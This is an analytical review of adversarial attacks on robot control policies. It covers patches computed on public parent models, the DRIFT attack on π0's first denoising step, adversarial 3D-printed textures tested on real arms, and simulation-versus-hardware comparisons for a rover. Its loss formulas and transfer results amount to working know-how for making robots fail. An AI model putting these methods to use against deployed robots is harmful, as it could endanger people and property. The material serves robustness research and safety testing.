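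## Attacks made on the public model behind a policy

UPA-RFAS, VLA-Hijack and the older patches are all computed on a robot policy that anyone can download, so they seem to threaten a secret policy only if a close relative is public. Most VLAs, however, begin as a public vision-language model, which developers then fine-tune on robot recordings. In October 2026, Pang and colleagues tested patches computed on this parent model, without using any robot policy. The patches made OpenVLA fail in about two thirds of episodes but had almost no effect on π0.5.

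### What the attacker has

The attacker knows which public model the developers started from and has a public set of robot images with instructions. The attacker doesn't know the policy's weights, outputs or command format, and has no other VLA to practise on. Pang and colleagues concede that the threat shrinks if the developers conceal which public model they used. Wang, Xu and Li study an attacker who starts with a model closer to the target policy, a public VLA that others have fine-tuned into their own policies.

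The patch covers 5% of the picture and appears in a random place in each episode, so it sometimes hides the object the robot needs. Each reported rate is an average over five patches computed from different random starts.

### Three objectives

The *vision objective* acts on the picture tokens that leave the projector, just before they enter the language model. Write $c_{ij}$ for the cosine between tile $i$ of the clean frame and tile $j$ of the patched one. The attacker minimises

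$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(c_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(c_{ij}/\tau)}+\lambda\,c_{ii}\right].$$

The logarithm works like the contrastive term in UPA-RFAS, but it compares tiles within one frame instead of whole frames, so minimising it scrambles which content appears where in the frame. The logarithm doesn't change if all the cosines drop by the same amount, so the term $\lambda c_{ii}$ also rewards plain dissimilarity. Both terms count every tile, including those the patch doesn't cover.

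The *concept objective* works deeper in the language model. The model's output layer holds a list of numbers for each word it can produce. Multiplying a tile's internal features by the list for "bowl" gives a rough score for how strongly that tile encodes a bowl. The attacker lowers these scores for the object in the instruction, its attributes and its position relative to other things. Prismatic-7B, the parent of OpenVLA and UniVLA, processes the picture before the instruction, so the tiles' features can't depend on the instruction, which only determines which words the attacker suppresses.

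The *joint objective* starts with the vision objective and adds the concept objective once the visual features have moved far enough. On LIBERO's Spatial suite, OpenVLA failed in 61% of episodes under this staged version, 58% under the vision objective alone, and 53% when both objectives ran from the start.

### Why fine-tuning may preserve a weakness

Pang and colleagues argue that robot recordings are far fewer and less varied than the data used to train the parent model. Fine-tuning changes the model's output from words to movements, but much of the parent's image processing should remain.

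A single linear layer shows how a weakness could survive too. Suppose the parent's layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ and fine-tuning adds a change $\Delta$. A patch that shifts the input by $d$ then shifts the output by $(W+\Delta)d$, and

$$\|(W+\Delta)d\|\;\ge\;\|Wd\|-\|\Delta\|\,\|d\| .$$

The attacker chooses a direction $d$ that the parent stretches a lot. If the parent stretches $d$ by a factor of 10 and fine-tuning can change any stretch factor by at most 2, the new layer still stretches $d$ by a factor of at least 8. If the parent stretches a direction by a factor of only 1, fine-tuning could reduce that factor to zero.

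Measurements on image classifiers are consistent with this. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) compared vision transformers with their fine-tuned versions and found that their features were more alike on adversarial images than on clean ones. Versions fine-tuned by training only a few parameters stayed closest to the original. In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) used CLIP, a public encoder trained to match images with captions, to compute faint image noise. The noise degraded the performance of more than 20 models built on CLIP, for tasks as different as object detection and captioning.

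OpenVLA is a harder case because its developers changed the public model a lot. *OpenVLA* reports that fine-tuning the vision encoder along with the rest was crucial, and that the final run went through the robot data 27 times. According to *MAPS* (2025), an earlier study, ReVLA, found that the DINOv2 half of the encoder lost much of its ability to represent depth. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) found diffuse, noisy attention in OpenVLA after ordinary fine-tuning. So the public model's visual abilities don't survive intact, though its vulnerabilities to adversarial attack might, since nothing in the robot training specifically removes them.

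### Results on OpenVLA and UniVLA

Pang and colleagues computed these patches on Prismatic-7B with simulated images. They also adapted EDPA and UPA-RFAS to the parent model, which meant dropping the parts of UPA-RFAS that need a VLA. Converted to average failure rates on LIBERO, the results are:

| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.25% | 6.92% |
| Random noise | 51.02% | 32.45% |
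| Plain grey | 51.85% | 25.65% |
| EDPA, adapted | 53.8% | 40.9% |
| UPA-RFAS, adapted | 58.5% | 44.15% |
| Vision objective | 64.5% | 51.95% |
| Concept objective | 58.6% | 43.5% |
| Joint objective | 66.8% | 54.05% |

The joint patch makes each policy fail about half of the episodes it would otherwise complete, but a patch of random noise makes it fail more than a quarter. More than half of the damage therefore comes from placing any unusual square at a random position. The remaining damage, 16 percentage points on OpenVLA and 22 on UniVLA, is far more than chance would explain and shows that the two policies inherited a weakness from Prismatic. The attack is much weaker than the best ones computed on OpenVLA itself, although those patches usually stayed in a fixed position.

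Real images worked as well as simulated ones. With BridgeData V2, the joint patch produced failure rates of 67.1% on OpenVLA and 53.15% on UniVLA. The concept objective's failure rates rose to 63.1% and 48.9%, apparently because real scenes contain more kinds of objects. Part of the gain remained when Pang and colleagues cut the number of real images to match the simulated ones. They ran all the episodes in the simulator.

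On OpenVLA, the joint patch raised the failure rate above that of noise by 27 points on Spatial but only 8 on Long. A simple explanation is that noise already makes 78.5% of Long episodes fail, which leaves few successes for the patch to remove. Compared with noise, the patch cuts the number of successes by nearly the same proportion on both, 41% on Spatial and 39% on Long. Pang and colleagues offer a more complex explanation, that Spatial tasks depend on locating an object precisely while long tasks fail for many other reasons.

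The patch had a surprisingly small effect on individual commands. On Spatial, it moved them only about a tenth further from the clean commands than noise did, yet the failure rate was 61% with the patch and 33.8% with noise. It may matter more whether the errors point the same way in frame after frame, which an average distance doesn't capture.

### How close the surrogate has to be

Pang and colleagues repeated the attack on OpenVLA with two other public models to test whether the attacker needs the true parent. LLaVA-1.5-7B has the same type of language model but a different vision encoder. PaliGemma-3B, the parent of π0 and π0.5, has a different language model and an encoder based on SigLIP. OpenVLA fails in 31.25% of episodes without a patch and in 51% with random noise.

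| Surrogate | Vision encoder | Language model | Vision objective | Concept objective | Joint objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic-7B (parent) | DINOv2 and SigLIP | Llama 2 | 64.5% | 58.6% | 66.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLIP | Llama 2 | 55.4% | 55.1% | 56.2% |
| PaliGemma-3B | SigLIP-based | Gemma | 51.0% | 50.2% | 51.3% |

Pang and colleagues conclude that transfer weakens with architectural distance, and that sharing the language model isn't enough. The second conclusion is well supported, because LLaVA's lead over noise is only 4 to 5 points, just beyond the margin of error of about 3 points for 2,000 episodes per condition.

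PaliGemma did worse than LLaVA even though OpenVLA contains PaliGemma's type of vision encoder and not LLaVA's, so the encoder doesn't seem to be the deciding factor. The shared language model, Llama 2, doesn't easily explain the difference either, at least for the vision objective, whose gradient never enters the language model. Llama 2 could help there only indirectly, through the projector that developers trained to feed it. Training data is another possible explanation, since Prismatic's developers used the data mixture from LLaVA 1.5.

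The biggest gap in the comparison is that it doesn't separate the effect of Prismatic's design from that of its weights, since OpenVLA shares the design and also started from those exact weights. Testing a second Prismatic, trained from a different random start, would show how much of the transfer depends on the shared weights and how much on the design alone. Hu and colleagues give some reason to doubt that the design has to match, because their noise also damaged models whose CLIP encoder had a different architecture from the surrogate's. The comparison also has only one victim, and its three surrogates differ in several ways at once, so "distance" describes the ranking but doesn't explain it.

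### When policies share the same encoder

World action models are robot policies that learn to predict how the scene will change along with the robot's movements. Several of them reuse the same public image encoder. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TAPDreamer*, computed a patch on such an encoder alone, using six frames from one task, and tried to move the encoder's output as far as possible. They made one patch for LIBERO and another for RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots:

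| Victim | Simulator | No patch | Random noise | TAPDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | LIBERO | 2.35% | 18.55% | 100% |
| DreamWAM, version U | LIBERO | 2.5% | 15.45% | 98.55% |
| DreamWAM, version J | LIBERO | 2.3% | 13.9% | 99% |
| FastWAM | RoboTwin | 9.14% | 20.8% | 100% |
| Motus | RoboTwin | 13.38% | 17.6% | 89.4% |

The patch covers 6.5% of the input, but about 79% of the change in the encoder's output (measured by squared size) lies outside the patch area, compared with only about 1% for random noise. An attention layer spreads the disturbance across the frame, in nearly the same direction for every scene. Patches made on OpenVLA had little effect on FastWAM. The failure rate was 24.15% with a UADA patch and 23.45% with a UPA-RFAS patch, about 5 points higher than with noise.

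These failure rates are much higher than those Pang and colleagues got from Prismatic, as one would expect if fine-tuning the encoder weakens an inherited attack. But TAPDreamer's task was also easier, because its patch always sat in the same corner. Its near-total transfer between models depended on that position. When Lu, Jiang and colleagues moved the unchanged patch to the other three corners, FastWAM failed in only 5% to 6.5% of episodes, about as often as with noise.

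They also tested the attack on an SO-101, a small physical arm, with 50 trials per condition. FastWAM's failure rate at putting a banana in a bowl rose from 8% to 100%, and DreamWAM's from 20% to 80%. They seem to have pasted the patch into the camera image rather than printing it. In that case, the test used a real camera and real motors but didn't cover the effects of printing or changes of viewpoint on the patch.

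### Why π0.5 barely reacts

Pang and colleagues attacked π0.5 using patches made on PaliGemma, the public model it was built on, with one patch for each of its two cameras. These patches produced failure rates between 6.1% and 7.8%, compared with 3.4% without a patch and 5.4% with random noise. A UADA patch made on OpenVLA, which π0.5 wasn't built on, produced a higher failure rate (12.3%) even when it was made from simulated images. This result doesn't fit well with the idea that transfer depends on whether one model was built on the other. Perhaps a surrogate trained to control robots, even an unrelated one, exposes weaknesses that a model trained on ordinary pictures doesn't have.

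Pang and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effect on π0.5 but test neither. One is that robot training updated much of PaliGemma and so moved π0.5 away from its parent. That may be true, but OpenVLA's training also updated the whole model, including the encoder. Running the same frames through each parent and its descendant, then comparing how far the features have moved, would help test this explanation.

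The other explanation is that π0.5's repeated refinement of its movements smooths out the disturbance. Comparing π0 with π0-FAST helps test this, because the two have the same backbone but π0-FAST outputs action tokens. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared these models and OpenVLA under 17 ordinary disturbances, such as blurred images, changed lighting, reworded instructions and noisy motors. π0 beat OpenVLA by 27.9 points but beat π0-FAST by only 5.1. Most of π0's advantage over OpenVLA therefore comes from something other than the way it produces movements.

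The study by Guo and colleagues is also one source of π0's reputation for robustness, but it used mostly random or generic disturbances and no patch optimised against π0. As with image classifiers, tolerance of random noise is little evidence of resistance to computed patterns. Guo and colleagues also found π0 very fragile to noise in its output commands. Noise of 2.5% of the maximum raised the failure rate to 47.6%, and at 5% π0 failed completely. An attacker who can shift π0's commands slightly therefore has a good chance of making the task fail.

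### DRIFT and the first denoising step

Tae and Lee attribute π0's apparent robustness to weaknesses in the earlier attacks. Attacks on visual features, such as EDPA, don't account for how π0 turns noise into movement. Attacks on the finished movement, such as UADA, have to send their gradient back through all ten refinement steps. Tae and Lee find that spreading an attack over many steps weakens it, because different steps require different changes to the patch.

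They measured the conflict. The gradients for the first and the last step have a cosine of about −0.35. Two arrows of length 1 at that angle add up to an arrow of length 1.14 instead of 2, so 43% of the effort cancels out. Over all ten steps, 55% cancels. DRIFT avoids the problem by attacking the first step alone:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v(A^{0},\tilde o)-v(A^{0},o)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $A^0$ is the starting noise, $v$ the direction in which π0 moves it, and $o$ and $\tilde o$ the observation without and with the patch. On π0, this objective broke 99.8% of the tasks that the policy could otherwise solve. Attacking the first three steps together broke 77.5%, and the first five 79.7%.

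To check whether gradient conflict was the explanation, Tae and Lee used a standard method that removes the conflicting parts of gradients before adding them. It raised the five-step attack's success rate from 77% to 100%, but the ten-step attack's only from 14.9% to 30.9%, with much of the conflict still present. The evidence for gradient conflict is therefore good over a few steps and less complete over all ten. Attacking any single one of the first six steps worked about equally well, so the first step is not uniquely vulnerable, but attacking it requires the least computation.

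In another experiment relevant to the smoothing explanation, Tae and Lee showed π0 the patch only during one early step and a clean picture during the rest. The error shrank at first, then grew about threefold, so refinement can evidently amplify an error as well as absorb it.

They report the share of solvable tasks that each patch breaks. Converted to failure rates over the four LIBERO suites, the results are roughly:

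| Patch, computed on the victim itself | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 3% |
| Random noise | 8% | 9% |
| UADA, adapted | 17% | 32% |
| EDPA, adapted | 29% | 4% |
| DRIFT | 99.8% | 99.3% |

The DRIFT patch covers about 2% of the wrist camera's image on π0 and 8% on π0.5. It makes the gripper close within the first seven commands, long before the arm gets near anything, and the robot then moves around with the gripper closed. Placing the patch over the gripper helps the attacker because the wrist camera moves with the gripper, so the patch always appears in the same position in the image.

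UADA's 32% on π0.5 comes from patches whose results varied widely. On the Spatial suite, its three patches broke 34.7% of solvable tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 46.2 points. Numbers like these arise when one patch breaks nearly everything and the other two almost nothing. An attack on the finished movement can therefore sometimes succeed against π0.5, and DRIFT's advantage is partly that it succeeds reliably.

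### Does the weakness transfer?

DRIFT shows that an attacker who has the policy's weights can break π0 and π0.5 in simulation about as easily as OpenVLA. A patch made on one of the two π models is less effective against the other. A patch made on π0 raised π0.5's failure rate to 11%, compared with 9% for noise of the same size, while a patch made on π0.5 raised π0's failure rate from 5% to 28%. Tae and Lee conclude that both models are vulnerable, but to different patterns, and that an effective attack needs the target model's gradients.

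Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, have since shown that it doesn't always. They computed a patch on FastWAM by disturbing the last internal features before the movement comes out, then tried it unchanged on other policies in LIBERO. The patch is a simulated square, 25 centimetres on a side, lying under the object that the robot has to handle. Both cameras see it in correct perspective. The table shows their patch beside DRIFT and UPA-RFAS patches that they also recomputed on FastWAM:

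| Victim | No patch | Random noise | UPA-RFAS | DRIFT | Their patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 7% | 23.75% | 51% | 65.25% | 75.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3.75% | 12.5% | 33.75% | 44.75% | 50.75% |

π0 failed more often than OpenVLA-OFT under all three attacks, the reverse of the order when the UPA-RFAS patch came from OpenVLA. The effect isn't just that of a large square under the target, either. On the Object suite, noise made π0 fail in 14% of episodes and the computed patch in 79%. FastWAM also produces movements by refining noise, which may help the patch transfer to π0. It can't be essential, because OpenVLA-OFT works differently and still failed half the time.

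A patch's effect depends heavily on its position. When Liu, Lin and colleagues put the same patch at three fixed places on the table instead of under the target, π0 failed in 23% to 50% of episodes. DRIFT's patch is a sticker only 2 to 3 centimetres wide, and its small size may partly explain why it transfers poorly between π0 and π0.5. At 32 pixels wide, it broke 0.4% of π0.5's solvable tasks. At 64 pixels it broke 8.9%, but noise of that size broke 6.5%. Nobody has tested a DRIFT patch made on π0 against π0.5 at the size and position that worked for FastWAM.

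## Textured objects carried from simulator to real table

Most adversarial patches for robot policies are squares pasted into the camera image, with the same size and shape in every frame. A printed patch on a real table, however, looks different whenever the camera moves. In 2026, two groups instead used a simulator to compute adversarial patterns for the surfaces of solid objects, then tested real copies of the objects on robots. The robots failed in 60% to 77% of trials, less often than in simulation, but neither group compared these figures with the real robot's failure rate without an attack.

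### How a moving camera weakens a flat patch

Suppose a camera looks straight down at a square patch on a table, then swings to one side by an angle $\varphi$. The patch's area in the image shrinks in proportion to $\cos\varphi$, so half of it is left at 60 degrees and about a sixth at 80. A cube of the same width also shows a side. Its visible area is proportional to

$$\cos\varphi+\sin\varphi ,$$

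which never drops below its value from directly above. Distance matters too. When a wrist camera closes in on an object from 80 centimetres to 25, the object's area in the image grows about tenfold, and detail that was too fine to see at first becomes visible. A camera on a fixed stand behind the robot's shoulder avoids most of these changes, but one on a mobile robot doesn't. Even with a fixed camera, an object turns once the gripper picks it up.

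Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, measured the effect of viewing angle in simulation. They attacked a small visuomotor policy, a network that turns wrist-camera images directly into movements without written instructions, whose task was to reach a can of tomato soup. They compared a texture wrapped around a solid object with a pattern on top of a thin slab, and optimised both the same way. Every episode began from a position where the policy normally succeeds, so its failure rate without an attack is close to zero.

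| Viewing angle | Misses the can, flat | Misses the can, solid | Goes to the adversarial object, flat | Goes to the adversarial object, solid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 77% | 79% | 73% | 78% |
| 30–40° | 65% | 74% | 46.4% | 64% |
| 60–70° | 48.8% | 55% | 15% | 40% |
| 70–90° | 44.2% | 56.6% | 10.6% | 34.2% |

The solid slab also becomes less effective at steep angles, but the drop is smaller. At the steepest angles, the policy still misses the can in 44.2% of episodes, although the slab rarely attracts the gripper. Some of these failures may come from the mere presence of an unfamiliar slab, which the comparison can't rule out because it doesn't include a plain one.

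A flat patch can keep working as the camera moves if the attacker computes it in correct perspective. Liu and colleagues use a square patch of this kind in *One Patch, Many Policies* and report that printed copies also disrupted a real robot. Unlike a texture, which fits only one shape, their patch works with different objects. When they moved the patch from under the first object to under the second in two-object tasks, the robot still handled the first object correctly in roughly nine out of ten failed episodes.

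### From a wrong movement back to the paint

To improve a texture, the attacker needs to know how each spot of colour on the object affects the robot's command. Unlike an ordinary simulator, a differentiable renderer computes how every pixel would change if the surface colours changed. Suppose a pixel takes 70% of its colour from one spot on the surface and 30% from another, and the light scales the result by 0.8. Raising the first spot's brightness by 0.1 then raises the pixel's by 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.056. The policy's gradient gives each pixel's effect on the command. The attacker multiplies this by the spot's effect on the pixel, then sums over all the pixels in which the spot appears to get the spot's total effect on the command.

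Drawing the whole scene this way is slow, so both groups draw only the attacked object with the differentiable renderer and insert it into the simulator's picture:

$$I=(1-M)\odot I_{\text{sim}}+M\odot R(\theta;\text{pose},\text{camera},\text{light}).$$

Here $\theta$ is the texture, $R$ is the differentiable renderer, and $M$ is 1 where the object is visible. The formula resembles the one for a pasted patch, but the attacker recomputes $M$ and $R$ for every frame, so the pattern turns, shrinks and disappears behind the gripper as paint on a real object would. As with printed road signs, the attacker averages the result over many viewpoints and lighting conditions.

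An attacker can also find textures without gradients. *DMT-Attack* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates natural-looking tablecloth textures, tests them in the simulator and uses the results to refine the search.

### Matching the two renderers

If the differentiable renderer draws a bowl slightly brighter than the simulator does, the optimiser may find a texture that works only on the brighter bowl. *UniTexture* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusts the renderer's lights and materials until an ordinary bowl looks the same in both, then fixes those settings. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, April 2026) aligns the camera geometry and the lighting. With ordinary textures, OpenVLA's failure rate on *Tex3D*'s combined images was within 1.2 points of its rate on the simulator's own images. With adversarial textures, OpenVLA failed in 88.1% of episodes using the full method,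 76.8% without the lighting alignment and 65.8% without the geometric alignment, compared with 24.1% for ordinary objects.

The mismatch is harder to ignore when the surface is large. In *RefCloth*, Liu and colleagues drew the same plain tablecloth with both renderers, and the policy's internal features differed by 8.6% to 25.7%. Write $b$ for this offset and $d$ for the change that the pattern causes. An attacker who compares the patterned cloth from one renderer with the plain cloth from the other maximises

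$$\|d+b\|^2=\|d\|^2+2\,d\cdot b+\|b\|^2 .$$

The middle term rewards patterns that push the features further along the direction where the renderers already differ, which is unrelated to the policy's weaknesses. Rendering the plain cloth with the differentiable renderer as well removes $b$ from the comparison.

### Luring the gripper to the wrong object

An adversarial object in front of a wrist camera has a problem that a patch in a fixed view doesn't have. If it merely disturbs the robot, the camera soon points elsewhere and the policy recovers. Lee and colleagues therefore designed their texture to attract the gripper, which also keeps the object in view. The main part of their loss is

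$$1-\cos(v,u)+\lambda\,\|p_{\text{adv}}-p_{\text{next}}\| ,$$

where $v$ is the direction in which the gripper will point after the next command, $u$ the direction from there to the adversarial object, and the last term the remaining distance. A further term shifts the network's attention from the can to the object.

In simulation, this texture made the policy miss the can in 81.8% of episodes. A version that only pushed the commands away from the correct ones caused misses in 15.2%, and the gripper almost never went to the bottle (0.04%). This low rate also serves as a control, since it shows that an oddly coloured bottle hardly ever attracts this policy by chance.

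Lee and colleagues began training with distant views, which fix the coarse shapes, and then used close-up views to add fine detail. Reversing this order lowered the failure rate to 69.4%, and mixing all distances from the start lowered it to 75.4%. The attention term added only 2.4 points.

The texture also caused failures in policies built around other image networks. The failure rate was 81.1% on the surrogate, a ResNet18, 78.3% on a ResNet34, and about 70% on both VGG16 and Inception-v3. The share of episodes in which the gripper went to the object fell further, from 79.1% on the surrogate to between 56.7% and 71.2% on the other three. All four are convolutional networks doing the same reaching task, so this is an easier test than transfer from OpenVLA to π0.

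### Cubes and cylinders on a Fetch robot

For the physical test, Lee and colleagues used a Fetch, a one-armed mobile robot, with a camera on its wrist. The target was the soup can in environment A and a cube-shaped object in environment B. They made an adversarial cube and an adversarial cylinder for each environment and ran 30 trials per object, combining five starting positions of the gripper with six arrangements of the objects. They counted an object as reached if the gripper came within 10 centimetres of it and no other object was closer.

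| Environment and adversarial object | Misses target, simulated | Misses target, real | Goes to adversarial object, simulated | Goes to adversarial object, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cube | 80.6% | 73.3% | 71.6% | 60% |
| A, cylinder | 84.6% | 76.7% | 76.2% | 73.3% |
| B, cube | 83% | 60% | 72.8% | 50% |
| B, cylinder | 85.4% | 63.3% | 75.4% | 53.3% |

On average, the failure rate dropped by about 8 percentage points in environment A and 22 in environment B. With 60 physical trials per environment, the margin of error is 11 to 12 points, so the drop in B is real but the one in A could be chance.

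Lee and colleagues give no failure rate for the real robot without the adversarial object, or with a plain object in its place, so the last column is better evidence than the failure rate. A policy that was merely disrupted could miss the can in many ways, but this one went to one particular object in 71 of 120 trials.

The 10-centimetre rule makes the test forgiving because the robot doesn't have to grasp anything, so friction and contact, which simulators model badly, hardly affect the result. The real robot also seems to have run the same policy that the attack was optimised against, so the results measure transfer to hardware but not between models.

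Two further tests made the object harder to see. The robot missed its target in 60% of trials in A and 50% in B when the object moved during the task, and in 56.7% and 50% when other things hid 40% to 70% of the object. The averages for still, fully visible objects were 75% and 61.7%. The gripper went to the moving or partly hidden object in 37% to 47% of trials. Because the pattern covers the whole surface, it evidently can still work when part of it is hidden.

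### Tex3D: repainting the object the robot must handle

Lee and colleagues add a new object to the scene, whereas Chen and colleagues attack VLAs by changing the surface of an object that the robot has to handle, such as a bowl or a milk carton, so the pattern is in view during the grasp. The optimisation gives extra weight to the frames that matter most for the movement, and in one example the grasp counts more than four times as much as the start. This weighting raised OpenVLA's failure rate to 88.1%, compared with 82.1% when all frames counted equally.

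The table gives average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites. Each row is a different texture, and each column a victim:

| Texture | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.1% | 4.7% | 4.6% | 2.8% |
| Random noise | 31.1% | 6.5% | 10.7% | 7.4% |
| Computed on OpenVLA | 88.1% | 66.7% | 39.7% | 32.1% |
| Computed on OpenVLA-OFT | 73.7% | 76.0% | not reported | not reported |
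| Computed on π0 | 52.5% | 42.7% | 71.8% | 54.8% |
| Computed on π0.5 | not reported | not reported | 60.6% | 69.3% |

A targeted version, which steers the gripper towards a different place, was slightly more effective. It produced the study's highest failure rate, 96.7% for OpenVLA on the Spatial suite, compared with 15.6% for ordinary objects and 24.6% for random noise.

Like flat patches, adversarial textures transfer strongly between closely related models. They also transfer surprisingly well from OpenVLA to the two π models, where their effect is far larger than that of noise. By contrast, the UPA-RFAS patch computed on OpenVLA did little harm to π0. The difference may be partly because the texture is on the object to be grasped, since flat patches also do more harm near the target.

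But Dai and colleagues found almost no transfer in the same direction. Textures that they computed on OpenVLA for a plate or a bowl made π0.5 fail in 3% to 8% of episodes, compared with 1% to 3% on clean images and 2% to 5% under random noise. Their attack is more demanding because one texture has to work on all ten tasks of a suite, whereas they report that Chen and colleagues compute a separate texture for each task. This difference can't fully explain the weak transfer, because shared textures computed on π0.5 itself made it fail in 23% to 67% of episodes. Transfer from OpenVLA to the π models will remain uncertain until someone runs both sets of textures in the same simulator.

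On the Spatial suite, OpenVLA failed in 75% of episodes with a bowl texture computed on the same copy of the model, 76% with one computed on the copy for a different suite, and 74% with one computed on π0.5. All three textures were meant to push the gripper upwards, but none noticeably did. OpenVLA also failed in 47% of episodes with random noise on the bowl, compared with 23% with the ordinary bowl drawn by the same renderer. Dai and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA is unstable whenever an object looks unfamiliar. If so, the failures caused by a texture computed on another model are weak evidence that OpenVLA shares a specific weakness with that model.

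The steering did work on π0.5, but the failure rate depended on its direction. A plate texture that pushed the gripper upwards made 67% of episodes fail, while one designed to push it downwards, the way it has to move anyway to reach the table, made only 9% fail.

### Tex3D on a Franka arm

Chen and colleagues also tested their textures on a real Franka arm with a single camera. They used a 3D printer to make both the ordinary objects and the adversarial copies, and ran 100 trials per task. For comparison, they tried the flat patches of Wang and colleagues, with and without averaging over viewpoints:

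| Attack | Failure rate on the real arm |
|---|---|
| Flat patch | 40.8–50.8% |
| Flat patch, averaged over viewpoints | 49.8–56.6% |
| Tex3D texture | 66.8–67.6% |

The ranges cover different positions. The plain patch's results are close to the 43% that Wang and colleagues measured on a UR10e arm. The solid texture beats the better patch by at least 10 points, and its results barely change with position. In simulation, the failure rate caused by the flat patch fell from 100% to 67.4% when the camera angle changed and to 63.4% when the object was rotated, while the rate caused by the texture stayed above 80%.

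This comparison tests textures against patches, not against an ordinary printed object, so it doesn't show how often the arm would have failed without an attack. If the arm would have failed at 20% of its tasks anyway, the texture causes failure in 59% of the remaining tasks. If it would have failed at 40%, the texture causes failure in 45% of the rest. The texture's lead over the patches doesn't depend on the failure rate without an attack.

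### Where the losses came from

OpenVLA's failure rate under Tex3D was 88.1% in simulation, 21 points above the rate on the real arm. This gap is close to the loss in Lee and colleagues' environment B, but the two aren't equivalent because Lee and colleagues compared simulated and real versions of the same task. The 88.1% is an average over LIBERO tasks. The real arm presumably ran OpenVLA too, but that is an inference from its single camera and seven-number commands.

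Lee and colleagues attribute their loss to lighting, shadows and print quality, but they tested only lighting. Under steady light, dimmer or brighter than usual, the real robot missed its target in 67% to 73% of trials in A and 60% to 67% in B, much the same as before. When a monitor cast changing light onto the scene, the rate fell to 50% in both. Steady brightness therefore explains little of the 22-point loss in B. Shadows and print quality remain untested, although print quality is a plausible cause. Lee and colleagues varied the light during optimisation, and Chen and colleagues varied brightness, contrast, blur and viewpoint, but neither group included the random colour errors that Athalye and colleagues had added to allow for their printer. An attacker could measure the effect of printing by photographing the printed object, putting its actual colours back into the simulator and running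 the attack again.

Changes of camera angle, rotation and position weakened the Tex3D attack by at most about 7 points in simulation. If the real trials varied no more than that, most of the 21-point drop must have another cause, perhaps the different tasks.

An accurate digital copy of the real scene would make transfer easier, and both groups had part of one. The soup can comes from YCB, a standard set of household objects with published digital models. Lee and colleagues simulated both environments with the adversarial shapes they later used on the robot. Chen and colleagues knew the exact shape of their objects because they printed them. Neither method includes a scan of the real table and its surroundings. The alignment in Tex3D matches the two renderers to each other, not to the real camera.

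Lee and colleagues also had an advantage because their victim policy's vision was trained in the same kind of simulator they used to compute the texture. OpenVLA and π0 were trained mostly on recordings of real robots, so an attacker's simulator is a less exact guide to what those models respond to.

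## Do failures in simulation predict failures on real machines?

Lee and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tested adversarial cubes and textured objects on a real table, but only ones that had already worked in simulation. Their results therefore can't show how often an attack that looks harmless in simulation does harm on hardware, which anyone using a simulator to judge a robot's safety also needs to know. Three recent studies compare simulation with hardware for very different disturbances: noise in a rover's camera image, interference with a robot arm's cameras and microphone, and boxes placed in an arm's way.

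### Noise in a rover's camera image

In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) tested a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot that follows a track marked with coloured tape. A convolutional network converts each front-camera frame directly into a speed and a turning rate. A run fails if the rover leaves the track.

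Their perturbation is a handful of round spots of random noise at fixed places in the camera image, covering less than a tenth of it. They looked for good positions by trial and error rather than by following a gradient. The search keeps a collection of candidates, picks one, and adds, removes, moves or resizes a spot. It keeps the new version unless some existing candidate beats it. Candidates compete on two measures, the number of pixels changed and the average change in the turning rate $\omega$ over a set $D$ of pictures:

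$$f_1(\delta)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big|\omega(x+\delta)-\omega(x)\big| .$$

$D$ contains 51 pictures that represent the different situations in 16,048 recorded pictures. The search also uses a map of how strongly each pixel influences the network's steering, and it tends to place spots where that influence is strongest.

In the simulator, the complete method produced perturbations that drove the rover off the track in 70% of cases (the median over repeated searches). This fell to 57.5% without the map and to 50% with a single picture instead of 51. Sohail and colleagues give no failure rate for the simulated rover without noise. The same network steered the rover during the search, in the simulator, and on the real track, so any difference between the simulated and real results comes from the surroundings and the machine.

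### Rebuilding the count

For the hardware test, Sohail and colleagues chose 30 perturbations that had driven the simulated rover off the track and 30 that had not, and ran each one once on the real rover. They report 28 misses, meaning real failures that had looked safe in simulation, and a recall of 0.6744. Recall is the share of real failures that also occurred in simulation. The total number of real failures $T$ therefore satisfies

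$$28=(1-0.6744)\,T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad T\approx 86 .$$

Of these 86 failures, 58 had shown up in simulation, and about a third had not.

There were only 60 perturbations, so 86 can't be a number of separate runs on the real rover. The simulator gives slightly different results each time, so Sohail and colleagues ran every perturbation in it twice and compared both results with the single real run. That makes 120 comparisons:

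| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on it | 28 | 31 |

About 43 different perturbations made the real rover fail. The real rover failed in 58 of the 61 comparisons where the simulated one failed, a precision of 95%. It also failed in 28 of the 59 comparisons (47%) where the simulated one stayed on the track. The 47% figure is based on about 30 different perturbations, so its margin of error is roughly 18 percentage points either way.

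These two shares are more useful to a tester than the recall, because the recall depends on how many of each kind the researchers chose to run. With the same two shares, the recall is 82% if 70% of a batch fails in the simulator but 18% if only 10% does, because most of the real failures then come from the large group that looked safe in the simulator.

Part of the 47% may come from the difference in track shape rather than the simulator's lack of realism. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter bends. Sohail and colleagues use this difference to explain why the real rover usually failed sooner, but they attribute the missed failures to friction, lighting, sensor noise and similar effects. The tighter bends could also explain the missed failures, since a slight pull to one side may be harmless on a straight but carry the rover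 over the tape in a bend. Running the 30 harmless-looking perturbations on a simulated copy of the U-shaped track would separate the two causes.

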